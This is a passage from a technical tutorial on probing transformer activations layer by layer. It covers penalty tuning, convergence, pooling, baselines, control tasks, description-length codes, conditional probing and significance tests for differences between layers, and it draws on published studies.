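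The penalty affects which boundary the probe learns as well as how confident it is. Under a very strong penalty with balanced classes, $w$ points along the difference between the two class means and ignores how the coordinates vary together. Under a very weak penalty, if the classes are separable, the probe approaches the separating boundary farthest from the nearest training examples. If every layer uses the same untuned $\lambda$, the accuracy curve may therefore compare probes close to the first kind in early blocks with probes close to the second in late blocks.

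*Standardising* removes most of the difference in scale. For each coordinate, the researcher subtracts the training mean and divides by the training standard deviation, using the same values for the test data. (LayerNorm instead normalises across the coordinates of a single vector.) *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which trains probes on stories, standardises each coordinate this way but divides by one when a coordinate never varies, to avoid dividing by zero. Such coordinates are common at the first pre state when every example ends in the same token.

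Standardising shifts and rescales coordinates, so hyperplanes can split the data in the same ways before and after. But it doesn't make read points fully comparable, because the coordinates may be correlated at one depth and nearly independent at another. Using normalised states throughout doesn't make them fully comparable either, because the norm's learned constants differ between layers, and LayerRoPE finds that their size and direction change together with depth.

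The researcher should also tune $\lambda$ separately at each read point, using the same grid of values and the same validation folds. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* tries five values from 0.01 to 100 for every probe and breaks exact ties in favour of the stronger penalty. The grid can easily be too narrow. In *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026), a study of encoders for EEG recordings, 45 of 120 selected penalties were at an end of the grid, 39 of them at the strongest value. The planned protocol didn't allow for a wider grid, so better values may have been outside it. In a layer sweep, it is best to extend the grid until the selected value is no longer at either end or the validation score stops changing.

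(Many programs, including scikit-learn, take the inverse setting $C$, so a *small* $C$ means a strong penalty.)

A large jump in accuracy between layers should appear under any sensible penalty. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) refitted the probes at 13 depths of TabPFNv2, a transformer for tables of data, with five values of $C$, which sets the penalty, from 0.01 to 100. Accuracy rose by 0.29 to 0.32 between layers 8 and 9 at every value. But moving from $C = 1$ to 0.1 or 10 shifted the average accuracy at individual layers by up to 0.012, enough to create or hide a one-point difference between adjacent layers. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that the penalty can also affect whether the probe finds a direction that the model uses.

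### Checking that the fit has finished

A probe that stops training too early can give the same result as a probe trained on a layer without the information. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Given part of the model's reasoning on a multiple-choice question, each probe predicted which of four options the model would finally choose. They tried nine combinations of learning rate (the size of each training step) and weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero, much like the penalty above). The table gives the test accuracy of the best layer for each combination.

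| Learning rate | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 0.01 | Weight decay 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 74.94% | 86.13% | 87.98% |
| 0.0001 | 76.19% | 79.15% | 79.48% |
| 0.00001 | 25.52% | 25.53% | 25.49% |

Someone who had tried only the smallest learning rate would have concluded that no layer contains the answer. These are also test accuracies, so if Boppana and colleagues used them to choose the best combination, 87.98% is slightly optimistic. Because they judged each combination by its best layer, the one they chose may work less well at other layers. For one of the smaller models, with 14 billion parameters, probes failed at most layers but worked at others. Boppana and colleagues suspect this was due to unstable training rather than a real difference between layers.

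A linear probe with a squared penalty is much easier to check, because fits from different random starting points must reach the same probe if they finish. The researcher can test whether a fit has finished by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the held-out predictions change. EleutherAI, a research organisation, found that linear probes on averaged activations did better with LBFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss, than with AdamW, the usual optimiser for neural networks. The most likely reason is that the AdamW fits hadn't finished.

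Nonlinear probes can converge to different solutions from different random initialisations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that results varied a lot with the initialisation, especially for nonlinear probes, and that choosing the best of many runs on validation data gave better probes. Choosing the best run makes sense for a probe that will be deployed, but for comparing layers it is safer to average the same number of runs at each layer, because choosing the best run improves results most where training is least stable.

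### Which token to read

The choice of token changes what an accuracy curve measures. The subject's number has to reach *blamed* from another position, so a curve for that token shows when the number arrives. The embeddings of *author* and *authors* already differ, so a probe on the subject can succeed at the first pre state, and the rest of its curve shows whether the number stays readable. The last token of a prompt is a common choice because the model's next prediction comes from that position. It works best if every prompt ends in the same token.

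*Mean pooling* averages the vectors of all tokens before probing. In the subject-number experiment, the average would include the vector at *author* or *authors*, so a probe could do well before any attention had run, and the rise in block 3 would largely disappear. Goel and colleagues tested both last-token and mean-pooled probes at every layer. Their last-token probes had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 at the embedding in all five model variants, then gained about 0.4 across the first block. Mean pooling was informative even at shallow depths. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer was 15 of 32 with the last token and 31 with mean pooling, though the best AUROCs were similar, at 0.993 and 0.997 respectively.

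Massive activations create another problem for averages over tokens, because they make the average depend on the length of the text. If the first token has a value of 1,000 in some coordinate and the other tokens have values near zero, the average is about 10 for a text of 100 tokens and about 20 for a text of 50. If positive reviews tend to be longer than negative ones, a sentiment probe might then improve abruptly across the MLP that creates the massive activation, even though that MLP did nothing with sentiment. Leaving the first token out of the average removes most of this effect, and if the classes are matched for length, length no longer helps the probe predict sentiment.

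*Attention pooling* learns which tokens to weight. With one head, the probe's score for a class is

$$\sum_{j} a_j\,(v \cdot x_j), \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot x_j}}{\sum_k e^{\,q\cdot x_k}}$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at token $j$ and the probe learns both $q$ and $v$. If $q = 0$, all the weights are equal and this is a mean-pooled linear probe, which is where EleutherAI's version starts its training. EleutherAI also adds a learned preference for earlier or later positions and uses up to eight heads. Kramár and colleagues pass each vector through a small MLP first. For very long inputs they replace the weighted average with each head's highest-scoring token, because a few harmful tokens can get lost among thousands of harmless ones.

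No method is the most accurate everywhere. EleutherAI compared mean-pooled, last-token and eight-head attention probes on three layers each of two small Gemma models. Mean pooling generally beat the last token on one collection of datasets and did worse on another. Attention probes mostly beat mean pooling on the first collection but were not clearly better than last-token probes on the second. A last-token probe is a special case of an attention probe, so the attention probes could have matched it, but they didn't reliably learn to.

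### A gap of 56 points at the same layer

The 87.98% accuracy that Boppana and colleagues report is for an attention probe. They also trained a linear probe that reads one token at a time. For both probes, they used the residual stream of DeepSeek-R1 on general-knowledge questions and averaged accuracy over positions in the reasoning, then over questions.

| Probe | Best layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
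| Attention probe | 32 | 87.98% |
| Linear probe on single tokens | 32 | 31.85% |
| Attention probe trained on random labels | 25 | 28.24% |

The linear probe barely beats chance, which Boppana and colleagues put at about 28%. Both probes did best at layer 32, where they had the same vectors available, so the layer must contain the answer. The linear probe does worse because the vector at an arbitrary token in the reasoning seldom contains the answer in a form that one fixed boundary can read. Boppana and colleagues think that the model updates its answer at particular tokens, which the attention probe can find and weight.

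The gap is also weak evidence that the answer is encoded nonlinearly within those tokens, because the probe in the equation above reads each vector through the linear term $v \cdot x_j$ and adds a way to choose among tokens. A linear probe at the right tokens of layer 32 might do very well. A mean-pooled linear probe would have been a useful third comparison, because it uses all the tokens but can't choose among them.

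Some of the gap between the linear and attention probes may come from training. The linear probe used the settings that Boppana and colleagues had tuned for the attention probe, and the sweep shows how much settings can matter. No probe, however powerful, can predict arbitrary labels on new questions, so the random-label result of 28.24% confirms the chance level but doesn't limit how much the attention probe may have computed itself.

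Another drawback of the attention probe for layer-by-layer work is that it gathers information from many positions, as the model's own attention does between blocks. Boppana and colleagues find that attention probes succeed from about layer 20 onwards. This shows the layer at which the answer becomes readable somewhere in the text so far, but not the layer at which it reaches any particular token.

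### Linear probes and stronger ones

Goel and colleagues give the usual argument for linear probes. A nonlinear classifier could reach high accuracy through a complicated boundary that corresponds to no direction in the residual stream, while a linear probe succeeds only if the two classes are linearly separable. A powerful probe might also compute the property itself from simpler information in the activations. Linear readability also matters because a transformer's attention heads and MLP neurons begin by multiplying the normalised stream by a matrix, so a direction that a linear probe can read is roughly one that the next sublayer could read in a single step.

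Pimentel and colleagues argued for the opposite choice in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They treat probing as an attempt to estimate the mutual information $I(Y;H)$, the amount by which knowing the activations $H$ reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$. Any probe gives a lower bound,

$$I(Y;H) \;\ge\; H(Y) - \text{cross-entropy of the probe}$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations. For two equally common classes it is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. A probe with an expected cross-entropy of 0.20 on new data shows that the activations contain at least 0.49 of this, and a better probe with 0.10 raises the bound to 0.59. On this view a weak probe only gives a looser bound, so researchers should use the best one they can find.

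The two positions answer different questions. Pimentel and colleagues are right that a failed linear probe proves little about whether the information is present at all. But they also point out that a representation can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. Measuring how much information is there therefore teaches us little about what the model has achieved by a given layer, and the form of that information is more interesting.

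Training both a linear and a nonlinear probe at every layer gives evidence about how the model represents information. If the nonlinear probe does well at a read point where the linear one fails, the information is there but not linearly readable. If the linear probe catches up a few blocks later while the nonlinear one stays level, the model has probably changed the form of information it already had. With the linear probe alone, this would look the same as new information arriving.

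A probe counts as stronger only if it performs better on held-out data. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) hid one of eight numbers in a text of about 16,000 tokens and probed an 18-block language model at the final token to identify the number. They tried five classifiers with 10,000 examples, and chance accuracy was 12.5%.

| Classifier | After block 1 | After block 10 | After block 11 | After block 18 |
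|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (logistic regression) | 19.4% | 47.7% | 95.3% | 74.9% |
| MLP | 22.1% | 28.9% | 91.2% | 54.9% |
| Random forest | 30.6% | 11.8% | 18.4% | 13.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 20.7% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 12.6% |
| PCA and naive Bayes | 15.6% | 16.6% | 65.5% | 28.2% |

The linear probe scored higher than the MLP after every block except the first. An MLP can closely approximate any linear classifier, so its lower scores must come from fitting too many weights to too few examples or from poor settings. A researcher who used only the MLP would have seen a decline of 36 points after block 11 instead of 20. After block 1, the random forest scored 11 points higher than the linear probe, which suggests that the residual stream there contains information a linear probe can't decode. The probe with the lowest validation loss at each read point gives the tightest bound there.

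### Vectors of unequal width

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) can bring stream states and the wider MLP hidden activations to a common width. It finds the directions along which the training examples vary most and keeps the top $k$.

Some of this reduction leaves a linear probe with a squared penalty unchanged. The 1,500 training vectors, once centred, span at most 1,499 dimensions. Any weight outside that span would increase the penalty without changing any training score, so the best probe has none. Keeping all 1,499 components, without rescaling them, therefore gives exactly the same probe as using the full 4,096 coordinates of the stream or the 14,336 hidden activations in a block of Llama 3.1 8B, and it is faster to fit.

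Keeping fewer components does lose information. Jia and Mu concatenated the vectors at three token positions, 10,752 numbers in all, and kept 128 components. PCA doesn't use the labels, so it may discard information the probe needs. Suppose plural and singular subjects sit at $+1$ and $-1$ along one direction, with little scatter. A probe could separate them perfectly, but the variance along that direction is only about 1. If 200 other directions have a variance of 4, the top 128 components will leave it out. This might happen at one depth and not at another, and the lost accuracy would look like a difference between layers. Repeating the sweep with several values of $k$ takes little compute and helps check for this. Like the means and standard deviations, the components must be computed from the training data alone.

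### The full sweep

If a study has to name one best layer, it should choose that layer on validation data and have a rule for ties. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), every architecture reached exactly 100% at two to four consecutive layers on a bracket-matching task, so the best layer changed with the random seed. The paper's rule is to take the shallowest layer within half a point of the maximum.

The sweep below saves a prediction for each test example as well as the average, because paired comparisons between read points need them.

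```text
fix the examples, labels, groups and token position
run the frozen model once; store H[r], one row per example, for each read point r

train, test = split by group             # same split for every r
folds       = split train by group       # same five folds for every r

for each read point r:
    for each probe type (linear, MLP):
        for each penalty in the grid:
            for each fold:
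                compute means and deviations on the fold's fitting part
                (replace a deviation of 0 by 1)
                standardise both parts; apply PCA if used, fitted on the same part
                train the probe until it converges
                record its loss on the validation part

        choose the penalty with the lowest average validation loss
        if it lies at an end of the grid, extend the grid and repeat

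        recompute means, deviations and PCA on all of train
        refit the probe on all of train
        (MLP: use several seeds and average their results)
        check convergence: double the steps and compare predictions
        save the prediction for every test example
```

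## Controls and statistics for differences between layers

The sweep gives the researcher one held-out accuracy per read point and a saved prediction for every test sentence. To interpret an accuracy of 84%, she needs to know what a probe could score without the information she is looking for. She also needs to know how large a difference between two read points chance alone could produce with 500 test sentences.

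### What each baseline removes

| Baseline | What a margin over it rules out | Varies with depth? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | Guessing the most common label | No |
| Text-only classifier | Predicting the label from the wording, without the model | No |
| Input embedding | Reading the label from the tokens themselves | No |
| Untrained copy of the model | Gains from the architecture that need no training | Yes |
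| Shuffled labels | Leaks and biased choices in the procedure | Only by chance |

The majority class, the text-only classifier and the embedding each provide one baseline accuracy for all layers. Subtracting it lowers the whole accuracy curve by the same amount, which may leave little accuracy above the baseline but can't change which layer is best. An untrained copy of the model has a separate accuracy at each depth, so subtracting those accuracies can change the ranking of layers.

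A margin over the majority class is the easiest comparison to report, but it can be very misleading. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) studied confabulations, or confident wrong answers. He asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, 784 factual questions and trained probes on the vector at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the answer would be right. On the 296 questions about facts from before the model's training cutoff, the best probe reached 84.8% accuracy, 32.1 points above the majority class.

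Kazei then trained classifiers that had no access to the activations. One that used only weighted word counts from the question reached 79.7% accuracy. Another reached 81.8% using features such as the question's length and subject area, together with a label for whether its answer was supposed to be well known. The probe beat this strongest baseline by 3.0 points, which is less than the standard deviation of the probe's accuracy across the five folds (3.8 points).

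Other margins in the same study held up much better. A probe that separated upcoming refusals from confabulations beat the strongest text baseline by 7.4 points, about four times the standard deviation across folds. On Llama 3.2 3B, the correctness probe beat it by 24.9 and 21.3 points on two standard question sets. (Many of the 784 questions came from templates, and Kazei didn't keep questions from the same template together when splitting the data, so the probes and the text classifiers may all score somewhat too high on them.)

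Everything in the activations comes from the prompt, so a good enough text classifier could match any probe. The margin therefore measures how much easier it is for a simple classifier to read the label from the activations than from the text. The comparison matters for a claim like "the model can tell that it's about to be wrong", but much less for the subject-number experiment, which tests when the number reaches *blamed*, not whether a classifier could read it from the whole sentence.

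### Sentiment that was already in the embedding

In *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) trained probes to separate positive from negative sentiment in Gemma 3 1B, using adjectives in fixed templates. Accuracy on 48 held-out prompts was 1.000 at the embedding, before any of the 26 blocks had run, and stayed there at almost every depth. None of the held-out adjectives had appeared in training, but words like *glorious* and *wonderful* have similar embeddings, so a boundary that puts one on the positive side usually puts the other there too.

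The probe had found real information about sentiment, but its accuracy started at the maximum, so the curve can't show what the blocks contribute. The sample was also small, with only 48 prompts. A perfect score on that many is compatible with a true accuracy of about 94%, and the dips to 0.98 and 0.96 in the deepest layers correspond to one and two misclassified prompts.

Leung then changed the task so that no single word gives away the answer. The prompts now included negations, so that *wonderful* and *not terrible* are positive while *terrible* and *not wonderful* are negative. Leung's probes read the average vector over all tokens. At the embedding, the sign of a linear probe's score within one template therefore depends on a sum $s + t$, where $s$ comes from the adjective and $t$ from the presence or absence of *not*. To classify all four cases correctly, the probe would need

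$$s_{\text{wonderful}} + t_{\text{absent}} > 0, \qquad s_{\text{terrible}} + t_{\text{not}} > 0$$

$$s_{\text{wonderful}} + t_{\text{not}} < 0, \qquad s_{\text{terrible}} + t_{\text{absent}} < 0$$

The two sums in the first line add up to the same total as the two in the second, and that total can't be both positive and negative. So no linear probe on the averaged embeddings can solve the task. Leung measured an accuracy of 0.500 at the embedding. Over the next seven layers accuracy was 0.59, 0.64, 0.56, 0.73, 0.88, 0.97 and 0.98, and it reached 1.000 at layer 8. The drop from 0.64 to 0.56 is a difference of five prompts out of 64, which could easily be due to chance.

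### Untrained copies and shuffled labels

An untrained copy has the same architecture as the model but random weights. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, tested a version of this baseline on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers above an embedding layer. They kept the trained embedding and randomized all the weights above it. For part of speech, their probe scored 91.3% on the embedding, 97.8% on the trained first layer and 95.7% on the randomized first layer.

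So 4.4 of the 6.5 points that the first layer appears to add need no training above the embedding. A random recurrent layer still mixes neighbouring words into each vector, and those neighbours help determine a word's part of speech. An untrained transformer's attention also mixes earlier tokens into each vector, so the same could happen there.

Comparing a trained layer with a random one can't show what training changed. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), who studied image networks in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the two layers differ in many ways at once. They therefore copied one property of the trained weights at a time into a random layer. Copying the weight matrix's singular vectors (the input and output directions it pairs) made the layer's input easier to reconstruct in 11 of 13 models.

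With shuffled labels, held-out accuracy should be at chance. Accuracy well above chance points to a fault, such as choosing settings on the test data. To catch near-duplicates that appear in both the training and test data, the researcher should shuffle labels by group, so that duplicates keep a common label.

One shuffle of the labels isn't enough to estimate chance accuracy. Leung reports a gap of 0.73 between real and shuffled accuracy at layer 3. Since real accuracy was 1.000, the shuffled probe must have scored about 0.27, or 13 of 48, whereas independent guesses would get 24 right on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Prompts that share an adjective or a template tend to be right or wrong together, which probably explains why a single shuffle gave a score so far from chance. With two balanced classes, the average gap can't exceed 0.5, so anything beyond that is noise.

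### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a harder control than shuffled labels, where there is something to learn but it has nothing to do with grammar. For part of speech, they draw a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and give that tag to every occurrence of the word. *Cat* might always count as a verb and *the* as an adjective. To do well, the probe has to recognise the word from its vector and memorise the tag. The *selectivity* of a probe is

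$$\text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

These are their results for a linear probe on ELMo. The untrained network is a random recurrent layer on top of ELMo's word embeddings.

| States | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

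Layer 1's accuracy is 0.6 points higher than layer 2's, but layer 2's selectivity is 5.4 points higher. The accuracy gap is unlikely to be sampling noise, because the evaluation set had about 40,000 words. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe uses a word's identity to predict its part of speech, and that word identity is easier to extract from layer 1. If so, layer 1's higher accuracy may not mean that it represents part of speech any better. Layer 2 also differs from the untrained network in selectivity, but barely in accuracy.

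Selectivity also depends on the probe's capacity. An MLP probe on layer 1 reached 97.3%, almost the same as the linear probe, but scored 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

Hewitt and Liang describe layer 2's selectivity advantage as consistent across all their probes, but the simplest probe for finding each word's parent in the grammatical tree was slightly more selective on layer 1 (6.7 against 6.2 on layer 2).

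In the subject-number experiment, a control task could give each verb a random label, shared by the singular and plural versions of a sentence. The test sentences would have to reuse verbs from the training set. If the researcher split the data by verb instead, the probe could not have memorised the test verbs' labels, so control accuracy would be about 50% at every depth and selectivity would just be subject-number accuracy minus 50 points.

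### Objections to control tasks

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind selectivity that the probe alone is responsible for success on random labels. The labels are random but depend on word identity, which the activations contain, so high control accuracy partly reflects the activations. The paper's prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real one. This made it look like the least selective probe in the study, but a separate test in the same paper indicated the opposite.

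From ELMo's first layer to its second, accuracy on the real task falls by 0.6 points and control accuracy falls by 6.0, so nearly all the change in selectivity comes from the control. A layer can become more selective just because it encodes less about word identity. Higher selectivity is therefore good evidence that the probe relies less on word identity, but weak evidence that the layer represents part of speech better.

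Selectivity is also hard to compare across tasks. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models for a word's inflection (such as past tense or plural) and for its lemma, the dictionary form. Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection in most languages and near zero for lemmas. Li and Subramani conclude that retrieving lemmas relies on memorisation, but add in a footnote that the task has thousands of classes, many of them rare. Another, simpler reason may be that a word nearly always has the same lemma, so the real task, much like the control, requires memorising a label for each word.

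Voita and Titov object on more practical grounds that tuning a probe to be selective, as Hewitt and Liang recommend, did little to separate the two ELMo layers. Tuned probes still scored 97.3% and 97.0% on them.

### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Voita and Titov instead measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, and wants to send the labels to Bob, who has only the activations. If both have a probe that gives the correct label probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total, called the *description length*, has to include the bits needed to get him one.

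In the *online code*, they both train the probe as they go. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels at $\log_2 K$ bits each, where $K$ is the number of classes. She and Bob then train identical probes on those examples, use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid x_j)$$

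Here $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples and $t_S$ is the size of the dataset. For 1,500 sentences about subject number, two read points might compare like this. **The figures are invented.**

| Labels to send | Probe trained on | Cost at read point A | Cost at read point B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | nothing | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| 200 | 100 sentences | 120 bits | 180 bits |
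| 400 | 300 sentences | 120 bits | 240 bits |
| 800 | 700 sentences | 160 bits | 200 bits |
| **1,500** | | **500 bits** | **720 bits** |

By the last block, the codelengths per label are close, at 0.20 and 0.25 bits. But the probe at A needed far fewer sentences to reach that level, so its total codelength is shorter.

The *variational code* charges for the probe directly:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \text{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_{i} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

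Training produces a distribution $\beta$ over the probe's weights instead of a single value for each. The first term measures how far $\beta$ has moved from a distribution $\alpha$ fixed in advance, so a complicated probe takes more bits to encode.

Voita and Titov got these results from the variational code, using an MLP probe on the same part-of-speech data that Hewitt and Liang used.

| ELMo states | Accuracy, real task | Accuracy, control | Code length, real task | Code length, control |
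|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 kbit | 267 kbit |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 kbit | 470 kbit |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 kbit | 612 kbit |

At the embedding, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to encode. Layer 1 had the shortest code for the real task, the opposite of the ranking by selectivity. Accuracy was also higher at layer 1, but by so little that the order of the two layers changed with the probe's random seed. The difference in code length was clear with all five seeds.

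In Voita and Titov's results, the variational and online codes rank the two layers differently on two of seven tasks, named entities and relations between words, where the gaps between the layers are small. Voita and Titov report that the codes agree, and the codes do agree for part of speech, where the online code gives 96 and 115 kbit for the two layers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which the variational code often gave loose estimates and the online code gave much tighter ones. The online code is also easier to run in a layer sweep because it needs only the ordinary probe, retrained on growing subsets of the data.

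Description length still depends on the type of probe and the amount of data. It also doesn't remove the contribution of word identity, because information about word identity that helps the probe also shortens the code.

### What a layer offers beyond the embedding

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, deal with word identity by giving it to the probe in every case. The usual comparison with an embedding $B$ subtracts one probe's performance from another's:

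$$\text{Perf}(h) - \text{Perf}(B)$$

Subtracting the embedding's information about a label from a layer's can hide what the layer contributes. Suppose a label has four equally common values, made up of two independent yes-or-no parts. If the embedding contains only the first part and a deep layer contains only the second, each gives one bit of information about the label, so the difference is zero. The layer seems to add nothing, although the embedding and the layer together determine the label.

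*Conditional probing* trains one probe on the embedding and the layer's vector joined end to end, and another on the embedding joined to a vector of zeros:

$$\text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])$$

In the example this gives 2 − 1 = 1 bit, which measures the information the layer adds without subtracting what it has dropped.

When performance is the negative cross-entropy in bits, the result estimates a difference in *usable information*. For a family of probes $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear ones, the remaining uncertainty about a label $Y$ given a vector $R$ is

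$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\big]$$

which is the lowest expected loss that any probe in the family can reach. Conditional probing estimates $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, h)$. Unlike mutual information, this quantity can grow with depth, because a block can make a property easier for the family to read.

In a pre-norm transformer, $h - B$ is the sum of the blocks' updates. A linear probe on $[B; h]$ computes

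$$w_1 \cdot B + w_2 \cdot h = (w_1 + w_2)\cdot B + w_2 \cdot (h - B)$$

so it has the same options as a linear probe on the embedding and the sum of the updates. Conditional probing then tests whether those updates add anything usable to the original token.

For part of speech in ELMo, the ordinary comparison put layers 1 and 2 ahead of the embedding by 0.20 and 0.16 bits. Conditional probing put them ahead by 0.22 and 0.20 bits, which halves the gap between the two layers. In RoBERTa, a 12-block transformer, Hewitt and colleagues found that part-of-speech information seemed to decay in later layers under the ordinary comparison. Under conditional probing, only the information that the embedding also supplies decayed, and the rest lasted into deeper layers. Conditioning didn't change the trends for named entities or sentiment.

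The joined vector is twice as wide, so the probe can overfit more easily and the estimate can be negative. The penalty needs tuning for both probes. For subject number at *blamed*, conditional probing would change very little, because the embedding there contains no information about the subject.

ELMo's two layers have now been ranked in four ways for part of speech:

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Better layer |
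|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, linear probe (Hewitt and Liang) | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1 |
| Selectivity, linear probe (Hewitt and Liang) | 26.0 | 31.4 | 2 |
| Variational code length, MLP probe (Voita and Titov) | 85 kbit | 103 kbit | 1 |
| Conditional information, linear probe (Hewitt and colleagues) | 0.22 bits | 0.20 bits | 1 |

The last row uses a different corpus and a coarser set of tags, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Conditional probing comes closest to measuring what a layer has computed about part of speech, and by that measure the layers are nearly equal. Hewitt and Liang were probably right that word identity accounts for part of layer 1's lead, but selectivity seems to overcorrect for it.

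### Whether a two-point gap is more than noise

With $n$ independent test items and accuracy $p$, the standard error of the accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{500}} \approx 0.016$$

so a 95% interval around 85% extends about 3 points in each direction. It would be wrong to conclude that a 2-point gap between two layers must be noise, because both probes answer the same 500 questions. Items that both get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better.

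Suppose 20 items are right only at layer A and 10 are right only at layer B. The gap is 10 items in 500, or 2 points. If the two probes were equally good, each of these 30 items would be equally likely to favour either layer, like 30 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10, in either direction, is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=20}^{30} \binom{30}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{30} \approx 0.10$$

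This is the exact form of *McNemar's test*. A $p$-value of 0.10 is weak evidence for a difference. The same 2-point gap would give $p \approx 0.002$ if the split were 10 to 0, and about 0.5 if it were 110 to 100, so two accuracies alone are not enough to judge whether a gap is significant.

The test assumes items are independent, but the 500 test sentences form 250 singular–plural pairs. If correctness within a pair has correlation $c$, the standard error is multiplied by $\sqrt{1+c}$, so $c = 0.5$ raises it from 0.016 to about 0.020. At the first pre state, the probe gets exactly one sentence of each pair right, so $c$ is −1 and the accuracy has no sampling error. A permutation test handles such cases. The researcher picks pairs at random, swaps the results of A and B for both sentences in each pair, and recomputes the gap. After several thousand repetitions, the $p$-value is the share of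 gaps at least as large as the real one.

Both tests treat the trained probes as fixed, so they estimate how these two probes would compare on new sentences, not how the comparison would change with other training data or seeds. Voita and Titov's reversals between seeds came from this variation in training. Measuring it requires retraining the probes on several splits or with several seeds.

### The bias from picking the best layer

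Suppose the probes at all 65 stream states of a 32-block model have the same true accuracy and their test errors are independent. The probability that every one of them scores less than $z$ standard errors above the truth is $\Phi(z)^{65}$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this to one half gives

$$\Phi(z) = 0.5^{1/65} \approx 0.989, \qquad z \approx 2.3$$

So the highest of the 65 measured accuracies would typically be about 2.3 standard errors above its true value. With a standard error of 1.6 points and the same true accuracy of 85% at every read point, the best one would appear to reach nearly 89%.

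In practice the bias is smaller, because the probes read overlapping information and make many of the same mistakes. If a test set happens to contain easy sentences, every read point scores higher, and this doesn't help any one of them to win. Only the part of the error that differs between read points matters. With a correlation of $\rho$ between every pair of accuracies, the excess shrinks to about

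$$2.3\,\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

standard errors. In the example with 20 and 10 items, the correlation is about 0.78, assuming that layers A and B score 85% and 83%. If all 65 read points were that similar, the winner would look about 1.1 standard errors, or 1.7 points, too good. Kazei estimated the bias for his own probes by shuffling labels and repeating the search over 29 layers. The best layer's margin over a text baseline averaged 0.6 points when there was nothing to find, and its 95th percentile was 1.3 points.

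If the researcher chooses the layer on validation data, the test accuracy of that layer is unbiased, because the test errors have no influence on the choice. The chosen layer might still be slightly worse than the best one.

Searching for the largest *jump* creates the same problem. About three of the 64 comparisons between neighbouring read points would give $p < 0.05$ even if accuracy never truly changed. Dividing the threshold by 64 (the Bonferroni correction) lowers it to about 0.0008, so a split of 12 to 0 passes but a split of 10 to 0 doesn't. A comparison that the researcher planned before seeing the curve doesn't need this correction.

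Neighbouring layers often have similar accuracy, so it's better to report a range than a single best layer. A simple rule is to include every read point whose accuracy is within one standard error of the peak. In the invented table for the six-block model, the peak is 94% at the post state of block 5, with a standard error of 1.1 points, and the range runs from the post state of block 4 to the mid state of block 6.

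Kazei reports ranges like this but uses the standard deviation across five folds, which is about $\sqrt{5}$ times the standard error of their average. His ranges are therefore wider than the rule above would give. For 153 questions on obscure facts, the best layer was 7, but the range ran from layer 1 to layer 28, and he warns against interpreting the peak.

The one-standard-error range is a rule of thumb with no fixed probability of containing the truly best layer. It also does not account for the pairing between read points, so it can include read points that a paired test would show to be worse than the peak.

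## What a change in accuracy across an attention or MLP step means

In the invented table for the six-block model, accuracy at the verb rises from 61% to 84% across the attention sublayer of block 3, and from 87% to 93% across the MLP of block 4. Even if a paired test rules out chance for both rises, they mean different things, because only attention can bring in information from other positions.

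### Why an MLP adds no information at its own position

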